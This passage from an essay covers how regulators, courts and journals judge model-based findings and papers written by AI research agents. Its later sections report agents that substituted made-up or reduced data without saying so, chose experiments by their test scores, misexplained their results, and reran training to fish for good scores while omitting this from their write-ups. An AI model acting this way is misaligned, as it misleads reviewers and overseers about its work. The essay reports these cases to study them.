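One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the pneumonia problem. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Here the model alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high.

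In the other example, a camera system checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume would also have serious consequences, but staff measure a sample from every batch as well. The model has less influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

The evidence in step 4 should match the risk. For a high-risk model, the FDA may want to know how the company chose the inputs, how it divided the data and whether the data represent the people concerned. For a low-risk model, it may ask for very little. An accurate account of how the researchers chose the inputs would have revealed the circular selection that critics suspected in the brain-scan study. If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can collect more, reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, or give up that use.

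The observation example has the same weakness as the pneumonia study, because everyone in the earlier trials was an inpatient. A reviewer could object because the FDA wants data relevant to the intended use, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

Neither part of model risk measures how plausible the model's claim was beforehand. Two models doing the same job would receive the same risk rating even if one relied on a known sign of disease and the other on a pattern that specialists think impossible. The second model's performance is more likely to result from a flaw, so it needs stronger evidence. The framework also excludes drug discovery, where a company might well first encounter a finding that contradicts expert consensus.

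The framework has no legal force, and companies may use another approach. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026. *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs updated in October, also described it as a draft.

The European Medicines Agency adopted its counterpart, a reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, in September 2024. It is also advice rather than law, but it does cover drug discovery. For late-stage trials, it goes beyond requesting documentation and advises companies to guard against leakage, test the model on newly collected data from a representative setting, and lock both the model and the data processing before they open the trial data. If they change either afterwards, the analysis no longer counts as confirmation.

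That procedure would have caught the error in the autism gene study, because nobody can train a model on patients who have not yet enrolled. It would also expose the kind of shortcut suspected in the retinal study, as long as everyone in the new group was photographed in the same way.

### What a judge must decide

Under the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, American courts once admitted a scientific method only if the relevant field generally accepted it. Some states still use that test, and a finding that most of a field rejects will usually fail it.

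The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. This was one of the Bendectin cases, and it turned on a contrary finding. The families' experts had re-analysed published data and concluded, against the consensus, that the drug could cause birth defects. The Court told judges to consider several factors:

- whether people can test the method, and have done so
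- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it.

Consensus still counts, but it no longer decides the matter alone. The families gained little from the change because the appeals court excluded their experts again in 1995.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Many courts had left these questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the testimony must persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets each requirement.

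A result inflated by data leakage could do well under the Daubert factors. If an expert had brought the autism gene model to court in 2022, they could have cited a peer-reviewed paper, a test on supposedly separate people and an error rate of 12%. Only general acceptance would clearly have counted against the model. The reviewers had missed the faulty code, so a judge relying on peer review would probably have learned of it only if the other side had hired someone to read it.

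### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who use AI, but it does not clearly apply when a witness without expertise reports what a program concluded. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an extreme example: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

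The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

The Justice Department objected that proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). The American Bar Association called it redundant (Lexvisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts were already seeing machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal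 cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

A third group worried that the rule would make things worse. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 partly addresses that concern. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side.

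The notes to the draft are more useful than the rule itself for catching bad models. They tell judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the system has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the result can overcome this presumption with validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee's position is close to Durán and Formanek's view that a reliable process can justify belief in an unexplained result.

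The reliability of the validation then depends heavily on who ran it. Data leakage produces a misleadingly low error rate, which could make a developer's own study look convincing. Independent evaluators with new data would avoid that problem, but the draft lists independence as a consideration rather than a requirement.

The committee decided in May 2026 to consult experts before taking draft Rule 707 further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again on 15 October, but Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) mainly describes the discussion of deepfakes and reports no decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

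Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee thinks it is a poor fit for AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the Canadian province is drafting its own civil rules on such evidence, with the text due in November 2026.

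### The same demand for established methods

Requiring error rates only from new methods would be unfair. In 2016 President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined forensic methods that courts had admitted for decades. It argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, only measured accuracy can establish that it works, whatever the examiner's experience, training or confidence. The right test is a "black-box" study, in which researchers give many examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes.

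PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprint examiners. In the FBI's study, examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, or about 1 in 600. In a study by Miami-Dade police, they made 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for chance, PCAST concluded that the true rates could be as high as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but wanted juries to hear these figures. It found that bite-mark analysis did not meet its standard and was unlikely to do so. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit.

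These results matter to a judge who must choose between a model and the experts who reject it, because the experts' agreement is separate evidence from their measured accuracy. If the experts have never taken a black-box test, the judge knows as little about their error rate as about an untested model's.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each rule would cope with the failures in earlier cases.

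| Rule | Force in late 2026 | Leak in the plan | Leak in the code | Shortcut shared by training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary unless a journal requires them | Usually visible | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary tool for reviewers | Usually visible | Usually missed | Visible if it comes from how researchers recruited people |
| Rerunning the code | Some journals | Missed | Missed unless someone reads the code | Missed |
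| FDA framework | Nonbinding draft | Usually visible | Depends on the test data | Depends on the reviewer |
| European reflection paper | Nonbinding advice | Usually visible | Exposed by new patients | Exposed if the new data lack the cue |
| Rule 702 | Binding in federal courts | Depends on the opposing side | Depends on the opposing side | Depends on the opposing side |
| Draft Rule 707 | Not in force | Depends on the opposing side | Exposed by independent tests on new data | Exposed if those tests lack the cue |

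### How the standard should rise with the stakes

The FDA's matrix leaves out the prior, but a short calculation can combine it with the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a finding that is true and *H* the harm of acting on one that is false, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the finding is true, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as requiring the odds in favour of the finding to exceed H / B. By Bayes' rule, the evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of more than

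(H / B) × (odds against the finding beforehand)

The claim in the illustrative calculation started at a probability of 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 against. If missing a discovery would be ten times as bad as wasting a study, H / B is 0.1 and a ratio of 1.9 is enough to justify the study. The first high score, with a ratio of about 2.7, meets that threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evidence needs a ratio of 19, and the high score and the test on a single scanner together give about 37. If a false finding does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, the evidence needs a ratio of 190, far more than those two tests provide.

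The fingerprint model shows how this works in practice, because people could use the same result in three ways.

The study's claim in the journal is that one person's fingers resemble each other more than strangers' fingers do. The model can support this by doing reliably better than chance, even if it isn't very accurate. A false claim would waste other researchers' time, but the journal could correct it. The study would have done well on the leakage items in REFORMS, though a careful reviewer should have questioned its p-value.

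A person the model picks out from 1,000 suspects as an investigative lead has about a 1 in 300 chance of being the culprit. By the formula, checking that person is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding the culprit is at least about 300 times the harm of checking an innocent person. Looking at existing records might meet that standard, but searching a house would not.

Yet this use has the weakest rules of the three. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply when a judge issues a search or arrest warrant, and a lead that helps police find other evidence may never come up at trial. A warrant requires probable cause, and a 1 in 300 chance would not be enough. But police can question or watch people without a warrant.

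**Evidence at trial.** A false match could now help to convict someone. If the other evidence made guilt as likely as not, a match from this model would raise the probability only to about 77%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally as H / B, that ratio implies a threshold of about 91%. (Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, and a jury weighs all the evidence together.)

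An expert presenting the match would also have trouble satisfying Rule 702. The researchers tested only clean, full prints, so the test does not show that the method works reliably on crime-scene marks. The draft Rule 707, which is not in force, would ordinarily require an expert if an officer ran the program and reported the answer.

A much better model would still need a bigger test. Suppose it made no false matches at all. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1 in 306, the limit PCAST calculated from the FBI study, researchers would need about 915 separate pairs of strangers, because

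(1 − 1/306)⁹¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

That would take 1,830 people if nobody appeared in two pairs, and the original test had 133. Even with that many people, the comparison with examiners would be loose, because examiners do the easier task of matching prints from the same finger.

### Objections to stricter rules

Validation costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than a university team or a criminal defendant can. Rule 707 would bind the defence as well as the prosecution, and requiring an expert could keep out evidence that helps an innocent person. Matching the requirements to the stakes answers part of this objection. Reporting how many separate people were in a test costs almost nothing, whereas a study of 1,830 people makes sense only for something as serious as trial evidence. But matching does not help a defendant who cannot pay for an expert when the stakes are high, so courts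 would have to fund one.

Critics also expect authors and companies to treat the requirements as a formality, and the *PLOS ONE* trial partly supports them. But some answers are easier to check than others. An author can write "no leakage" in good faith and be wrong, as Wang and Avillach's paper shows. With a list of anonymous patient codes for the training and test sets, an editor could check in seconds whether any patient appears in both.

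The worry about protecting incumbents is strongest where general acceptance is the test, because the people whose methods a finding threatens often decide whether to accept it. Daubert reduced that power but did not remove it. PCAST's approach is fairer because it applies the same measure to newcomers and established experts, though it can still favour the established experts. Fingerprint examiners, for example, have a far lower measured rate of false matches than the model, so a court would be right to treat their evidence differently.

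Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies often treat their models as trade secrets. But independent testers do not always need the code. They can run the program on new cases with known answers, so that data leakage in the developer's test cannot raise the score. The notes to Rule 707 therefore mention research licences that give outsiders access.

Testing from outside may not explain why a program fails, though, and a program that relies on a shortcut can still pass if the shortcut also works on the new cases. A defendant may therefore need to see the code as well. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to the code of TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixed DNA samples. A protective order allowed the defence's experts to look for faults without making the code public.

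## Findings produced by AI research agents

Journals, regulators and courts mostly assume that a person did the research and can answer questions about it. An AI research agent carries out several steps of research itself, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses and writing up results. It typically combines a language model with software that lets the model run code and search the literature for hours or days. The AI co-scientist only proposed its hypothesis about bacteria, and people had run the experiments, but other agents also run the analysis and write the paper.

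AI research agents can produce papers cheaply and quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. There may, however, be nobody who knows how an agent's result came about. When a reviewer doubted the fingerprint finding, Guo's team investigated what its network was using. But a person who submits an agent's paper may know no more about the analysis than the reviewer does.

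An agent can also try many analyses before reporting one, which changes what a high score means. In the illustrative calculation, a false claim had a 30% chance of a high score. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and reports the best, that chance becomes

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

A true claim is then almost certain to score highly too, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 2.7 to 1.03 and the score provides almost no evidence that the claim is true. In practice the ratio would fall less, because ten attempts on one dataset would not be fully independent. People also make repeated attempts, but an agent can make them overnight, and a reader who sees only the paper cannot count them.

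### Experiments chosen by their test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that its answers could not have appeared in the training data of the agents' language models. Each example was a row of coloured shapes to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule.

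To test two AI research agents for leakage, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has not seen those labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither agent appeared to have used the test labels, but three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy for a different reason. In several runs, including those three, the agent had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this.

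The clearest fault was in how the agents chose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection step five finished experiments, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and make the same choice both times. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from none. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. Critics of the brain-scan study suspected similar selection, but in these agents it was part of the software and could affect every project.

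The researchers found no sign that the agents deliberately chose flattering measures of accuracy, though the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected the choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks, choosing 47% from the easiest group when it could see earlier methods' scores and 18% when it could not. These tests used language models that are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to newer agents.

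Luo and colleagues then asked another AI model to audit 800 projects, half of them flawed. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and a step-by-step log of what the agent had done.

| What the auditor saw | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, log and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

A flag based on the paper alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so an editor should ignore it. When the auditor also has the log and code, the ratio is 2.6, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 72%. The improvement was largest for leakage, where the auditor with full access flagged 83% of the leaking projects and 22% of the others. However, the researchers had planted leaks by hand and edited the logs to match, and natural leaks may be harder to find.

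### Right results with wrong explanations

An audit for leakage would not catch a sound result with a false explanation. In Eulig (2026, *Position*), agents used data from a physics simulation to determine whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice can distinguish muons from electrons, two kinds of particle. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about a billionth of a second of the first one, which is higher for muons.

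In seven of 28 runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but either explained it in a way that its own data contradicted or claimed that it held more widely than the tests showed. Three of these agents measured the share of each event's photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of its duration. At 10 metres from the detector, that share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst of light. In fact, muons do, with 0.37 of their photons arriving within the first billionth of a second, compared with 0.17 for electrons. Electron events contain more photons, and a few late ones stretch the event's duration, so most of the rest fall into its first quarter. At 25 metres, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles and could not separate them, which no one could have predicted from their explanation.

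Eulig also gave five agents a false hint about which particle produces more early light. All five rejected it because it contradicted their data. One of them then defended its choice of measure with claims that its own tables contradicted, so an agent that corrects one error may still make another in the same report.

Eulig proposes a check that takes little effort: retesting the claimed result under conditions the agent had not relied on. This caught the claims that were too general. Recalculating with the measure known to work caught the rest, but this second check cannot be used on a new discovery because nobody yet knows the right measure.

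### Rejected papers and inflated scores

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, and additional computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Both facts may have made them harsher, but they gave specific reasons for the rejections.

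One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few methods failed, it concluded that no method of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Such a negative result could mislead an institution weighing a contrary finding. If experts believe a pattern does not exist, an agent that looks briefly and finds nothing will seem to confirm their view, even though such a weak search would probably have missed a real pattern.

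Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. In five instances a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught each error before the final draft.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a less successful test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If scores vary randomly around a method's true level, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard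 deviations above that level.

The logs showed that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

The task may explain the difference between the two studies. Kirgis and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one of their questions, and it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. Epoch AI had given the same model a number to raise. A contrary finding also often rests on one impressive number, so an editor should ask how many runs it took to produce that number.

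### Where agents match the experts

Agents do much better on well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The experts' solutions were the answer key, but two problems did not specify which conventions to use, and the grading allowed for the agents' choices.

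An editor who compared only the final numbers could reject a correct answer because it used a different convention from the expert's. The expert may also have made a mistake. The test cannot show how often experts do, but if they erred as often as this agent appeared to, once in 50 problems, either side would be equally likely to be at fault in a disagreement. An expert's disagreement with a well-defined calculation is therefore a reason to redo the calculation, not to reject the paper.

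The lesson does not extend far beyond such calculations. The problems applied known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so they did not test for the false explanations that Eulig found. Some of the experts had also used AI to help solve their own problems, so the researchers could not rule out leakage. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where someone must first choose a theory and the right question to ask about it.

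### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics has a decisive check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A proof written in a language such as Lean is precise enough for a program to verify every step.

The invariant subspace problem is one example. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample found by a Claude model, along with a proof in Lean, showing that the answer is no.

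*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate checkers. The auditors also traced the definitions to confirm that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces. A false theorem has almost no chance of passing such checks, so the likelihood ratio is large enough that even specialists who had been nearly certain of the opposite answer would have to change their minds.

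A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

A proof can also settle a question without explaining the answer. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers have accepted it. Nobody can yet explain why the proof works, but the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it.

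Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to extend this approach to other sciences. An agent writes its argument in Lean, a program checks the logic, and a person reviews only the assumptions and conclusions. In four simple tasks, such as predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools, the proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and people had to read 16 to 97 of those lines.

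Writing an argument in Lean makes its reasoning easier to check, but its assumptions about the world still need evidence. For example, a valid Lean proof could conclude that pneumonia patients with asthma are safe to discharge if it assumed that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. Acting on that conclusion could kill people. Lean also cannot establish whether DNA in a tumour sample came from a microbe or from the patient.

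| Claim | Decisive check | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| A well-defined calculation | An independent recalculation | Whether it answers the scientific question |
| A better training method | New runs and unseen test data | Whether the comparison is fair and the method new |
| A biological or medical pattern | New measurements | Whether they would expose the suspected flaw |

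### More papers than people can check

Agents can write papers much faster than people can check them. One system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper needed three reviewers for four hours each, reviewing them all would take 1,200 hours of experts' time.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules for one kind of paper. In October 2025 its computer science section began to require that survey articles pass peer review before it would post them. Jiaqi Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, links the change to the ease with which AI can write papers that contain no new research results. The rule keeps unchecked surveys off the site, but it passes the work of checking to journals and conferences instead of reducing it.

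Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work. AI has greatly reduced that effort but has not made papers correspondingly easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as plausible papers bring rewards.

Ma would shift some of the work of reviewing back to authors. An author knows the structure of an argument while writing it, but every reviewer has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma therefore wants authors to supply a "blueprint" with the paper, a map linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers can check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype. But an agent could produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, so a blueprint would help only if false links are easier to spot than false sentences. A journal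 could test this by planting errors in both.

### Logs, preregistration and independent checks

Of the rules proposed for agents' papers, requiring full logs and code has the most direct evidence behind it. Luo and colleagues' auditor was nearly useless without them, and Epoch AI's researchers needed the logs to learn why the models had repeated their runs. Most developers do not meet this standard. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

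Publishing these records is feasible. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which its developers released with the plans, event records, claims, reviews and code. But some logs have to stay private. Kirgis and colleagues withheld one agent's detailed logs because the human paper on the same question was still unpublished, and logs of medical research could reveal patients' data. In such cases an editor could let a reviewer inspect the logs in confidence. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because the agent's own summary can leave out the reruns.

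Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the standard for success before collecting the data. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) preregistered the prediction that an automated research system would make better discoveries if a model's proposals faced stricter automatic checks. They tested this in 100 paired comparisons in each of two areas, factory scheduling and computing for vehicles. The prediction failed in both, and preregistration kept them from quietly replacing it with a more successful one. They used a very small language model, so the result is weak evidence about today's best agents.

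Their plan also had a flaw that other researchers could avoid. Part of the prediction required three levels of strictness to give different results, but the two lower levels chose the same proposals in 199 of the 200 comparisons, so that part could not be tested.

As with registered reports, a plan gives little protection unless somebody else holds the test data, because an agent that has already seen the results can write a plan to fit them in seconds. Agents should not need a plan for exploration, where they may find a pattern that nobody thought to predict, but they should need one to test that pattern later.

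The third proposal is to have the claim checked by a system or laboratory independent of the one that made it. Running the same agent again does not count. Three of Eulig's agents separately chose the same misleading measure, so their agreement did not show that the measure was sound. Using a different company's model is better but can also fail. Two other models gave wrong explanations in three of the eight runs Eulig did with them.

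The journal should also choose the checker. Kirgis and colleagues' agents consulted several AI reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one. When reviews were negative, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same design.

Running a proof through another proof checker can be enough to check a theorem independently. A biological claim needs testing in another laboratory, because any flaws in the original samples would also affect a second AI system's analysis of them. Checking a paper that cost $15 to write could therefore require months of laboratory work, so someone has to decide which claims justify it.
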